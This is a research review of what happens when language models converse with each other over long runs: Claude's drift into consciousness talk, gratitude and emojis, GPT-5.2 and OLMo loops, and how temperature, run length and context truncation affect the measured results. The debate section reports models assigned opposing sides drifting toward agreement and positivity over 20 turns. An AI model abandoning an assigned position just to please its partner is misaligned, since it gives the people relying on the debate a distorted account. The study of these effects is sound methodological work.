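Comparisons between temperatures have to allow for chance differences between runs. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran pairs of 30-step loops, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, from the same prompt at the same settings, and grouped their final states into clusters. When each step added to a growing text, the two loops ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. At that rate, one conversation at T = 0.5 and another at T = 1 could easily end differently by chance, so each temperature needs several runs from the same prompt.

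Some studies vary temperature in discussions with a set task. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents choose between two opinions after learning how many others hold each. For Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, the probability of adopting an opinion depended on the majority in almost the same way at T = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If a group converges because its members follow the majority, changing the temperature within this low range should have little effect on convergence. But the agents could not introduce a new subject, and the test did not include temperatures near 1, which are common in chat.

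*LLM Discussion* (2024) covers a wider temperature range, from 0 to 2, in discussions where models think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Their answers shared fewer phrases as the temperature rose, but their creativity scores did not improve. From T = 1.6, the models produced nonsense, including unrecognizable symbols. This older study used a different measure but found the same separation between wording and content. Its results also suggest that the T = 2 setting in open conversation is well beyond the useful range for some models.

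*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares T = 0.3 with T = 1.0 in discussions where three agents propose research ideas. The experiment has 50 runs for each of 20 topics at each temperature. The standard error of an average over 50 runs is about a quarter of that over three runs, so a study of open conversation with 50 runs per condition could detect much smaller effects than one with three.

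No published experiment appears to vary top-p in a free-running dialogue. The closest evidence comes from programming agents, which also work through many turns and read their own earlier output. Roush and colleagues found little difference between sampling rules at T = 1. At T = 2, Qwen3.5-9B with top-p solved none of 100 software problems because its commands became garbled within a few turns. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also solved none with top-p at that temperature, but solved 72% with top-nσ.

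The sampling rule could determine whether a conversation at T = 2 has any subject. If the open conversations were repeated with min-p or top-nσ, the text might stay readable at high temperatures. The experimenter would also need to record how many candidate tokens remain at each step, since top-nσ often leaves only one.

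## Conversations of 20 to 50 turns at fixed settings

Most published accounts of models in free conversation cover a few dozen turns at fixed sampling settings, so they can't show what temperature does. But they include many more models than the temperature sweeps, some with 200 conversations each, and they give a rough idea of when a theme appears and whether repeated wording comes before or after it.

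### Claude Opus 4 by turn 30

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances quickly began discussing consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then expressed gratitude to each other, and later used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached subjects such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages.

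Word counts cover 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. Every one contained the word "consciousness", on average 96 times. That alone is weak evidence of convergence, because two AI models with no task might raise the subject in their first messages. "Eternal" and "dance" are stronger evidence, because each appeared in at least 99% of the conversations and neither had any obvious connection with the prompts.

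Averages from such counts can mislead because a single long string of symbols can make a symbol look typical of the whole set. The spiral emoji averages 15.0 uses per conversation, or about 3,000 in total, but 2,725 of them are in one conversation. The other 32 conversations that use it average fewer than nine each.

Anthropic's account of these conversations omits the temperature, so a setting below the default of 1.0 could have caused some of the repetition. The phrase "by turn 30" also doesn't specify when a conversation became spiritual, which could have been at turn 9 or turn 29. It is also unclear whether a turn means one message or one from each model.

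The change is much less common when the model has a task. Anthropic also ran automated behavioural tests in which Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In about 13% of these, the model entered the same spiritual state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web and ended with lines about a gateless gate. The share was far smaller than in the open conversations, even though the tests ran up to 20 turns longer. The partner was also different, at least in the published example, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Such a partner may return gratitude less readily than a second copy of Claude. Because the tests stopped at 50 turns, we don't know whether the rest would have changed later.

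### The option to end the conversation

When Anthropic let the two instances end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they usually stopped before the spiritual language, emojis and silence. These later stages therefore appear mainly when the program keeps prompting them for another message.

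Much of a 30-turn transcript, particularly its late stages, may therefore consist of text written after the models have stopped producing new content, when each goodbye only prompts another.

This comparison is confounded, however, because the program has to tell the models that they can leave, which may itself make them finish sooner. A better test would give every pair the option to leave but, in half the conversations, record the request and continue anyway. The late stages should then appear in that half after the first request.

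Early endings can also distort a count taken at a fixed turn. Suppose 60 of 100 conversations reach mutual gratitude and end at turn 7, while the other 40 discuss a puzzle until turn 30. A count at turn 30 would include only the puzzle conversations, although most of the 100 reached gratitude. An experimenter who offers an exit should count the final state of every conversation and record its length.

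### Why Opus 4 scores 35% in one count and at least 90% in another

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with another instance of itself, starting from different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table shows which topic dominated most often for each model. The card's text gives no figure for Opus 4, so that one comes from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web page of notes on the card, where it was read off a bar chart.

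| Model | Most common dominant topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performative aspects of the exchange | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

Anthropic doesn't explain why Opus 4 scores so much lower than in 2025. The drop is too large to be chance, because the margin of error for 35% of 200 conversations is about seven percentage points. Any error in reading the chart is probably small, since the same notes give about 72% for Sonnet 4, which matches the card.

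The figures most likely differ because they were counted differently. The 2025 figure includes every conversation that explored consciousness, self-awareness or the models' own existence and experience, while the 2026 figure includes only those in which consciousness was the dominant topic. A conversation with eight turns on consciousness, nine on gratitude and thirteen on cosmic unity would count toward the 2025 figure but probably not the 2026 one. In the 2025 word counts, "consciousness" and "perfect" both appear in all 200 conversations, but a word can appear in a conversation without being its main subject.

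How much Mythos Preview differs from Sonnet 4 depends heavily on how the categories are defined. Consciousness dominated fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's conversations. Uncertainty, mostly about the model's own experiences, dominated half, and *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* puts introspection at about another 30%. By the broad 2025 definition, Mythos Preview might therefore score around 80%.

The two cards also classify endings differently. The 2025 card counted emojis and empty messages as part of the spiritual state, while the 2026 card put celebratory affirmations, emoji exchanges and blank messages in separate categories. The 32% of Opus 4.1 conversations that ended in the celebratory state therefore excludes any that went on to exchange only emojis or blank messages.

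The wording of the seed prompts could also have contributed, since "act freely" might invite performance where "Feel free to pursue whatever you want" invites discussion. Neither account states the sampling settings, so those may have changed too. Applying both definitions to the same transcripts would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions. They can't explain everything, however, because Sonnet 4 scored 72% and Opus 4 about 35% under the same classification.

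The endings changed more clearly from one generation to the next. No conversations with models from the 4.5 generation onwards reached the celebratory state, although zero cases in 200 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Exchanges of single emojis ended 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's. In 55% of its conversations, Mythos Preview remained coherent but repeatedly discussed why the conversation couldn't end. In one, the two instances discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet together, and then took turns promising that the next symbol would be the last.

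Anthropic found that all the models lacked direction when they had no outside goal. Some pairs invented a small task at the start, but it faded within a few turns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has a chapter on model welfare that covers interviews and task preferences, but its table of contents lists no section on self-interactions.

### The habits of GPT-5.2 and OLMo

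Models from other developers also have their own habits. In 30-turn conversations that began with one of five open invitations, GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures and improve them version by version. When the opening prompt asked for a conversation about climbing, the two instances moved from climbing styles to how gyms grade routes. They then polished a sentence about those grades and ended up sending each other the same two lines, "Grades are local." and "Different gym, different scale."

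Prohibiting a behaviour in the system prompt may only delay it. One prompt told GPT-5.2 not to design frameworks, number its versions or build decision trees, and asked it to talk as a person would. The two instances began by discussing why busy days can feel alike, but by turn 22 they were working through a branching decision system, so a 20-turn run would have suggested that the prompt worked. With the same prohibitions and climbing as the set subject, the conversation stayed on climbing, and further runs gave much the same result. The models still analysed each move step by step, as GPT-5.2 otherwise does with procedures, so the subject was easier to control than the style.

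Training can strongly affect the onset, as shown by OLMo, an open model with published versions from different points in its training. In one group of early versions, the conversations fell into verbatim loops between turns 2 and 11. One instance would say that as an AI it had no personal desires, the other would thank it for its understanding, and both would then repeat themselves. Late in the stage where the model learns from example answers, all five conversations ended in two-step loops like this one. After training on preferred answers, the conversations became varied again and included programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Towards the end of the last stage, reinforcement learning, four out of five conversations turned into quiet, meditative exchanges.

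Conversations from the released versions of OLMo had no single theme. Some got stuck in farewells that kept the same structure and sentiment but changed wording every time, so string matching would miss the repetition.

The temperature for these runs is unpublished. A low setting could have contributed to the loops, but it can't explain the differences between versions of OLMo in the same experiment. The small number of runs is a bigger problem, because five loops in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

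### Debates that turn into agreement

Ko and Geiping made agreement harder by having one model support a proposal and the other oppose it. Their 20-turn debates began with a neutral statement on a topic such as zoos or free college. A separate model rated every message for traits such as agreement and positivity.

The debates became friendlier anyway. Agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. Positivity rose from 0.16 to 0.48, and the share of arguments that were rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. A drift towards warmth like the one in Claude's free conversations can therefore happen without an open prompt and in other models. The friendlier tone did not always come with a change of opinion. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions when they faced a different model, while Grok 4.1 kept its extreme position.

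Ko and Geiping report model-specific endpoints, based mainly on a separation score. The score divides the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final messages. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as separation, and all eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. Selected debates of a model with itself also returned to comparable regions of meaning in three repeats, and discussions without assigned sides showed the same pattern.

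However, the score can't fall below 1. If W is the average squared distance of a model's final messages from their centre, and g is the distance between the centres of two models A and B, then

separation score of A = [W(A) + W(B) + g²] / W(A) = 1 + [W(B) + g²] / W(A)

Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, but comparing g² with the value expected by chance is more informative. For Grok 4.1, which scored 1.55, the published figures imply a g² of about 0.10 from its nearest neighbour, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the two models had the same centre, sampling 20 topics for each would give a g² of about 0.02 by chance. The models therefore differ, but Grok's endings vary more from topic to topic (a spread of 0.31) than its average ending differs from Gemini's.

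These regions probably reflect style more than subject, because Ko and Geiping subtract the average embedding of all messages on the same topic before comparing messages. This subtraction can make thematic convergence look like divergence. Suppose an embedding were a single number, and the average were 2 for zoos and 8 for free college. If a model stays on topic and its debates end at 2 and 8, both endings become 0 after the subtraction and look identical. If both debates end in the same farewell, at 5, the endings become 3 and −3 and look far apart.

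The spread across topics grew in five of the eight models, most of all in Claude Opus 4.5, where it reached 2.6 times its initial value. The debates may have ended in different ways, or they may have left their topics for a shared one. Ko and Geiping ran Claude Opus for only 10 turns to save money, so its endpoints come from an earlier stage than those of the other models. Opus 4's free conversations had barely passed the gratitude stage by turn 10.

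When two different models debated, each usually finished somewhere between its own normal endpoint and its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved on average 27% of the way towards its partner, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do. In Anthropic's results, too, Haiku 4.5's conversations were most often about the conversation itself. Because the two experiments were very different, their agreement is good evidence that the trait belongs to the model.

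### Two models that see only the last message

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* describes its settings in the most detail. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, with at most 50 tokens per message. Both models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, were base versions with 12 to 13 billion parameters, trained only to continue text. The 50 conversations started from sentences in news articles, novels, scientific papers and other sources. In this paper a turn is one message from each model, so each 25-turn conversation has 50 messages.

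The researchers inspected the conversations and judged that 35 of the 50 fell into repetition. One began with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops and then turned into a list of local places, in which every sentence began "I like to go to the local". The other conversations often drifted from their first subject, and some suddenly produced code or numbers. The paper reports no subject shared across the conversations, so the results show convergence in wording but no sign of thematic convergence.

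Each model received only its partner's latest message, so the loops formed without either model seeing a long record of repetition. In this respect the experiment resembles the chains that feed back one short text at a time, and its results may not apply to dialogues where both models see the whole transcript.

The repetition began early in some conversations and close to the end in others, so the cut-off probably affected the total. If the chance of starting a loop were constant, a total of 70% after 50 messages would mean a 2.4% chance per message, and 91% of conversations would loop within 100 messages. Alternatively, some opening sentences might never lead to a loop. Onset times would differ between the two cases. With a constant chance, about 38% of the conversations should loop within the first 20 messages and another 32% in the remaining 30.

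An automatic test of the same conversations marks a conversation as repetitive when the distance between consecutive messages stays below a threshold for three steps in a row. The test would miss loops like OLMo's, in which each model repeats its own phrase but the two phrases differ. The two-step comparison from the paraphrase experiments would catch both kinds of loop.

Low-entropy decoding at a temperature of 0.7 could explain many of these loops, but a temperature of 1 might not have removed them. In Roush and colleagues' "Continue." experiment, half of the texts sampled with top-p at a temperature of 1 still ended in a loop.

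### The order of theme, style and repetition

| Conversation | Beginning | Later | Last recorded state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness, then gratitude | Spiritual and poetic language | Often emojis or blank messages by turn 30 |
| Two Claude Mythos Preview (example) | Uncertainty about their experiences | A sonnet | Goodbyes that don't end |
| Two GPT-5.2 on climbing | Climbing styles and grades | Polishing one sentence | The same two lines |
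| Debates with assigned sides | Rebuttals and hedging | More agreement | Positive tone by turns 18–20 |
| Two early OLMo versions | Stock phrases | Verbatim loop by turns 2–11 | The same loop |
| Mistral and Llama 2 | The opening sentence's subject | Drift to other subjects | Repetition in 35 of 50 |

In finished chat models, a theme usually appears first, a shared style develops around it, and repeated wording comes last. A loop that low-entropy decoding produces at turn 25 therefore can't have caused a change of subject at turn 5. A low temperature could still have made the favoured subject more likely at turn 5, and conversations run at a single setting can't rule that out.

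Base models and partly trained ones often fall into a loop without first settling on a theme. A study that counts only repetition will therefore identify different models as converging than one that counts only topics. For example, the released OLMo versions have no common theme, but some of their farewells would still count as convergence in form.

Results also differ on how firmly a model holds to its theme. Opus 4 reached the spiritual state from most open prompts but from only about 13% of task-driven ones, and a set subject combined with prohibitions kept GPT-5.2 talking about climbing. Anthropic's open prompts all invited the models to do whatever they liked, so we can't tell from them whether conversations that start with gardening and with tax law would both arrive at consciousness. Thirty turns are also too few to establish that an exchange of emojis or farewells is permanent, since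 a conversation may leave such a state after hundreds of rounds.

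## Runs of up to 1,000 rounds and the choice of run length

Only a longer run can show whether a conversation stays where it was at turn 30. The longest free-running dialogues with detailed measurements appear to be 15 three-agent conversations that Kong and colleagues ran for 1,000 rounds, or roughly 7,000 messages, each. They used GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, with three runs per model and the same open prompt as in the temperature sweep.

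The stated temperature was 0.9. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts only its default setting, so its runs probably used 1.0. No runs of this length used other temperatures, so these runs can show how long a conversation takes to settle but not how temperature affects that time.

### Fifteen conversations of 1,000 rounds

The average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten rounds of the same conversation was 0.192 (95% confidence interval 0.165 to 0.220). To check whether the conversations were still moving away from their first rounds, Kong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the distances in the second half. The distance rose by 0.0011 per 100 rounds, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.597).

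The slope is not significant, but the data are fairly precise, which limits how large it could plausibly be. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.003 to +0.005 per 100 rounds. Even at the upper end, the average distance would have grown by less than 0.03 over the last 500 rounds.

The figure of 0.192 is less informative about early changes. The first ten rounds contain about 70 messages, more than twice as many as the 30-turn conversations in which Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to spiritual language. A change that fast would happen within the first block, so the conversation would appear to have stayed close to its start. An experimenter studying early themes needs to use the first few messages as the reference point.

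In a separate analysis based on word counts instead of embeddings, Kong and colleagues found that the conversations narrowed. They used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to calculate an effective number of topics for each ten-round block. This number is 1 if a block has a single topic and 2 if it is evenly split between two. The average fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100. The decline appeared in all 60 versions of the analysis, which varied the number of topics in the model and the random starting point.

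But conversations can each narrow to a different topic. The five models also remained easy to tell apart, so they did not all settle into the same endpoint. A classifier trained on separate 200-round runs identified the model behind 93% of the first 200 rounds and 99% of the last 200.

### Clusters that belong to particular runs

Kong and colleagues also sorted each model's 300 blocks, 100 from each run, into clusters of similar meaning. A block's cluster depended much more on its run than on how far the conversation had gone. They scored how well the clusters matched the runs and the stages of the conversation, with about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The scores for runs ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across models, while those for stages never exceeded 0.14.

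A score of 1.00 means that, for at least one model, each run spent all 1,000 rounds in its own cluster, which no other run entered. In other models, some clusters appeared in several runs. Phi-4 had two that appeared in all three of its runs, one mostly about clarifying tasks and context and the other about feedback and learning. Some runs switched clusters, at different points and in no common order, and others never switched.

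If 1,000 rounds were enough for the starting point to stop mattering, a model's runs should spend similar shares of their time in the same clusters. At least one model's runs clearly did not. However, the clusters were only 0.162 apart on average, and the program had to find at least two even if the conversations hardly differed, so some clusters may be variations on one theme.

### Predicting the plateau from the first 50 rounds

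If the beginning of a conversation predicted where it would level off, experimenters could stop much earlier. Kong and colleagues tested this by measuring each round's distance from the first round and fitting a curve to the first 50 rounds:

D(t) = d∞ × [1 − exp(−γ(t − 1))]

Here d∞ is the level the curve approaches and γ is the speed of the approach. For example, with d∞ = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, the distance would be 0.19 at round 21 and 0.28 at round 51. The researchers then extended each curve to rounds 951–1,000 and compared it with the observed average.

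| Model | Average size of the error | Average of observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.102 | +0.102 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.066 | +0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.061 | +0.046 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.054 | −0.025 |
| Phi-4 | 0.034 | +0.012 |

Across all 15 runs, the prediction missed by 0.060 on average, and predicted and observed levels correlated at 0.69. The two columns are equal for GPT-5.6 Terra, so all three of its runs ended further from their start than predicted. Kong and colleagues found no statistically significant bias for any model, but a test on three runs can easily miss a bias.

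The analysis also doesn't compare the curve with a simple baseline, such as guessing the overall average for every run. In the block measurements, the late distances of the 15 runs had a standard deviation of 0.056. If the single-round distances varied by the same amount, guessing the average would give a typical error of about 0.045, which is smaller than the curve's. Single rounds may vary more, in which case the curve could still be useful.

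The correlation suggests that early rounds contain some information about the later level. But 50 rounds are about 350 messages, so this result doesn't support predicting a long run from 30 turns. The curve also requires the distance to level off, so it can't predict a late switch to another cluster.

### Adding noise every 30 rounds

A settled conversation should return to its usual region after a disturbance. Kong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-mini in three runs of 200 rounds. Every 30 rounds, the program added unrelated passages to the agents' prompts but did not store them in the agents' memory, so they disappeared from the input afterwards.

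The passages pushed the conversations away only temporarily. Outside the disturbed stretches, the average distance from the first block was 0.203. Compared with the default runs, noise raised within-run diversity by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.04, and hardly changed cross-run diversity. These results are consistent with the conversations returning to their usual region, but the uncertainty also allows for a lasting increase in within-run diversity of 0.13, about as large as the default value.

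Distance from the first block also can't show whether a conversation returned to the subject it had just left, because a new subject could be at a similar distance from the start. Comparing the text after each disturbance with the text just before it would test this more directly.

### Other long runs

Most other long experiments give the models tasks, tools or outside input. For example, the start-up Andon Labs let Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each run a radio station for six months. The four began with the same prompt and a $20 budget but behaved very differently, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. Since each model ran only one station, the differences could come from the models or from chance events early in each run. The models also dealt with listeners and sponsors, so these were not free-running dialogues.

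*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which agents worked without a task, reading their own earlier output and keeping a persistent memory. The agents developed patterns specific to their model, but all fell into cycles of reflection and planning. Each agent worked alone, so the study can't show whether a partner would have changed their behavior.

In image loops, a change can take a long time to become obvious. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* describes an experiment in which Gene Kogan repeatedly asked ChatGPT to show the same photograph five seconds later. The early pictures were plausible continuations of the scene, but hundreds of frames later the people had become grotesque caricatures and everything else had disappeared. The sudden changes of motif in the picture-and-caption loops came similarly late.

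### Why the reported rate depends on where the run stops

Suppose a conversation has a 2% chance per turn of entering some state. By turn n, the share of conversations that have entered it is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 45% by turn 30, 64% by turn 50 and 98% by turn 200. Three laboratories using these run lengths could seem to disagree about the same model at the same settings.

A conversation that reaches the last turn without entering the state is right-censored, meaning the experimenter knows only that entry, if it ever happens, comes later. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* reports 15 such conversations out of 50. Counting them as conversations that never repeat would mistake an effect of the chosen run length for a property of the models. If the chance per turn stayed constant, longer runs would also raise the share of task-driven Claude Opus 4 tests that turn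 spiritual, from 13% within 50 turns to 75% within 500.

A small sample of short runs can also miss a state that nearly every long conversation reaches. If none of ten 30-turn conversations enters the state, the true rate at that length could still be about 26%, because at that rate all ten would miss it 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). A rate of 26% over 30 turns corresponds to a chance of about 1% per turn. If that chance stayed constant, 95% of conversations would enter the state by turn 300.

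Ending a run can also make a temporary oddity look like an attractor if it occurs just before the end. One comment on the LessWrong post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* discusses a conversation in which a model seemed to reveal that it was secretly human. Its partner responded and asked a question, but the conversation then ended at its 30-turn limit. The commenter therefore thought the episode looked more like a temporary slip than an attractor.

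### Onset curves

An onset curve shows the share of conversations that have entered a state by each turn. If all conversations have the same length, the experimenter can simply count. If some stop early, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, can take the missing turns into account. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses it for dialogues in which a model may eventually give an unsafe answer, treating those that stay safe for all ten turns as censored. The estimated share that has not yet entered the state is

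S(t) = ∏ (1 − d_i / n_i), over all turns i up to t at which a conversation enters

where d_i is the number of conversations that enter at turn i and n_i is the number still running that have not entered before. For example, out of ten conversations, two enter at turn 10, three stop at turn 20 because of a server fault, one enters at turn 40 and the other four reach turn 50. At turn 10, S falls to 0.8. At turn 40, one of the five remaining conversations enters, so S falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The estimated onset by turn 50 is therefore 36%, whereas a simple count gives 30%.

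This method assumes that stopping is unrelated to the state. This is normally true of a server fault, but it may not be true of a goodbye between two Claude models, so an experimenter should count goodbyes as a separate outcome.

To compare temperatures, an experimenter can estimate the chance of entering at each turn. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that can end a 20-step episode by making a claim:

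log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + Xβ

Here h(t) is the chance of the event at step t if it hasn't happened before. The term α_t lets this chance change over time, and X describes the experimental setting. If X is 1 at a high temperature and 0 at a low one, the high temperature multiplies the odds of entry by exp(β) at every turn. The table shows what would happen if the high temperature doubled the odds from a starting chance of 2% per turn.

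| Chance of entry per turn | Entered by turn 30 | Entered by turn 50 | Entered by turn 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 64% | 98% |
| 3.9% | 70% | 86% | More than 99.9% |

The onset curves would show that temperature changes how soon conversations converge but hardly changes the share that eventually do. An experimenter would therefore find a large effect of temperature at turn 30 but almost none at turn 200.

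A single average onset time can also combine two effects, whether a theme appears at all and how soon it appears. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, similarly separates whether a comment gets a reply from how quickly the reply comes. One temperature might make a theme appear sooner, while another might increase the share of conversations in which it never appears. In a short run, both effects change the number of conversations that reach the theme, so longer runs are needed to tell them apart.

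### Why a flat average doesn't establish a final state

Kong and colleagues say only that the flat second half of their runs is consistent with a plateau. Individual conversations can still change theme while the average stays flat. In the earlier two-theme example at T = 1, each stay on theme B lasts only 100 turns on average, but the long-run share of conversations on B stays at 91% because as many conversations enter the theme as leave it.

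Distance from the start can hide movement even in a single conversation. Suppose three subjects are all 0.2 apart and a conversation begins on the first. If it then switched between the second and third every 50 rounds, its distance from the start would stay at 0.2. Comparing each block with earlier blocks from the second half would reveal these switches.

Rare exits are harder to detect because they may not happen during the experiment. If a conversation left its region once every 5,000 rounds on average, 15 conversations of 500 rounds each would produce an average of 1.5 exits, and about 22% of such experiments would have none. Theory predicts this kind of metastable behaviour, and no slope test can rule it out. An experiment with no exits gives only a lower limit for the average stay. For 7,500 rounds without an exit, that limit is about 2,500 rounds at 95% confidence, assuming a constant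 chance of leaving.

### More runs or longer runs

An experimenter with a limited budget has to choose between many short conversations and a few long ones. To measure the benefit of more runs, Kong and colleagues produced six 200-round conversations for each of the five models. They estimated the standard error of cross-run diversity by leaving out one run at a time and measuring how much the diversity changed.

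| Model | Standard error with 3 runs | Standard error with 6 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.108 | 0.033 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.097 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Average | 0.066 | 0.033 |

Doubling the number of runs halved the average error, a larger drop than the fall to 0.047 predicted by the usual square-root rule. Part of the improvement may come from the leave-one-out method used to estimate the error, which tends to overstate it most when there are few runs. With three runs, leaving one out leaves only a single pair to compare.

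With three runs at each of two temperatures and the average error from the table, cross-run diversity would have to differ by about 0.18 between the temperatures to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level. With six runs at each temperature, a difference of about 0.09 would be enough. Thirteen of the sixteen cross-run differences in the temperature sweep were smaller than 0.18, so three runs were too few to detect most of them.

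Longer runs are also expensive when the program sends the whole transcript at every turn. At 300 tokens a message, the models process about 130,000 tokens of earlier messages in a 30-turn conversation and about 13.5 million in a 300-turn conversation. The input for one 300-turn conversation therefore costs about ten times as much as the input for ten 30-turn conversations, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

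If the chance of entering a convergent state is the same at every turn and no conversation has entered one, ten runs of 30 turns give the same upper limit on that chance as one run of 300. The ten runs take less compute and also show how much conversations differ. But they can't reveal a state that appears only from turn 100, or show how long a conversation stays in it. A sensible design therefore combines many runs of moderate length with a few much longer ones.

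### A procedure for choosing the length

1. Define the state before looking at the results, and require it to last for several turns. For example, a conversation might count as having reached consciousness only if the subject dominates five consecutive messages. A single mention would then not count as an arrival.

2. Run a pilot well beyond the planned length. For an experiment of 50 turns, six pilot conversations of 500 turns at each of the lowest and highest temperatures would be a reasonable start. Cooling can delay arrival, so a pilot at a single temperature might suggest a length that is too short for the others.

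3. Draw an onset curve for each setting and choose a length beyond the point where the slowest curve levels off. At a constant chance of 2% per turn, 90% of conversations have entered by turn 114, so 50 turns would be too few. If a curve is still rising at the end of the pilot, report the whole curve and the number of censored conversations instead of a final percentage.

4. Start from different seed prompts, such as gardening, tax law and grief, with several runs of each. Early on, conversations from different prompts should be further apart than conversations from the same prompt. If they share a destination, this gap should almost disappear. If it remains, the runs are either too short or heading to different places.

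5. Test the slope of the second half against a tolerance chosen in advance. The whole confidence interval has to lie within the tolerance, since a non-significant slope alone could come from noisy data. With a tolerance of 0.03 over 500 rounds, the long runs by Kong and colleagues would pass. With a tolerance of 0.02, they would not. Plot every conversation separately as well, because opposite movements can cancel out.

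6. Disturb the conversation late in the run. Copy the transcript, add an unrelated message to one copy and continue both for at least as many turns as the conversation originally took to settle. The undisturbed copy shows how much the conversation would have moved anyway. Repeat this with several conversations, since two copies can drift apart by chance even without a disturbance.

The experimenter should also set a maximum length beforehand, because repeatedly extending the runs until the slope looks flat makes it more likely that a conversation will pass the test during a pause.

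## Truncated context, summaries and retrieved memory

A 30-turn conversation usually fits into the model's context window, but one that lasts hundreds of rounds may not. The program then has to leave some of the conversation out of the input, and what it leaves out can affect where the conversation goes next.

### How soon the window fills

At 300 tokens a message, 30 turns add up to 9,000 tokens. That overflows an 8,000-token window but takes up less than 5% of a 200,000-token window. Truncation is therefore unlikely to explain the results of 30-turn studies of recent models.

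Kong and colleagues ran conversations among three agents for 1,000 rounds. If each agent wrote one 200-token message per round, the transcript would reach 600,000 tokens. Reactions bring the average to about seven messages per round, so the total could reach 1.4 million tokens.

| Window, in tokens | Messages of 300 tokens | Rounds of seven 200-token messages |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 26 | 5 |
| 200,000 | 666 | 142 |
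| 1,000,000 | 3,333 | 714 |

Messages could be shorter than the 200-token limit, so a window may hold more rounds than this. But even a 200-round run could reach 280,000 tokens, so these experiments' results depend on the memory system as well as the model.

Some forms of convergence can delay truncation because they shorten the messages. If the first 25 messages of a conversation have 300 tokens each, they use 7,500 tokens of an 8,000-token window. If the two models then exchange single emojis at about 5 tokens a message, the remaining 500 tokens hold about 100 more messages. The opening would start to drop out at about turn 126, instead of turn 27 if the messages had stayed at 300 tokens.

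An opening instruction can also lose influence while it is still in the input. Ko and Geiping cite Li and colleagues, who found in 2024 that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. If eight rounds consist of sixteen messages of 300 tokens each, they contain 4,800 tokens, and a 50-token instruction would make up about 1% of the text.

### What truncation removes

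Suppose two models discuss gardening for 20 turns and consciousness for the next 80. Gardening still makes up 20% of the full transcript, but an 8,000-token window, which holds about 26 messages, now contains only the discussion of consciousness. Truncation can remove that discussion only after the models have stayed off the subject for about 26 messages. It also can't break a verbatim loop of two alternating messages, because the latest two messages are always in the window.

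Truncation removes the seed prompt first, unless the program keeps it permanently as a system prompt. In the basic two-model loop, only model A receives the seed prompt, so truncation removes it only from model A's transcript.

A simple copying model shows how a context window can affect a conversation's themes in the long run. In this model, each new message takes its theme from a randomly chosen message in the input, and the conversation begins with 13 messages on gardening and 13 on consciousness.

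If the input is the full transcript, the early messages continue to influence later ones. The share of each theme settles at a level that differs between conversations, and gardening's share ends up between 31% and 69% in about 95% of them. If the input is only the last 26 messages, one theme eventually disappears from the window and can't return. This takes roughly 250 messages on average, and about four times as long if the window is twice as large.

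In this model, truncation therefore narrows each conversation but doesn't create a common theme, since half the conversations end on gardening and half on consciousness. But a real language model can bring up a subject that isn't in its input, so a lost theme could return.

### What summaries and retrieval remove

A summary might replace a hundred identical farewells with one sentence, such as "The two models said goodbye repeatedly." This removes the copies that make further repetition more likely, so it could end a verbatim loop. But if the program also keeps the last few messages word for word, the loop could continue from them.

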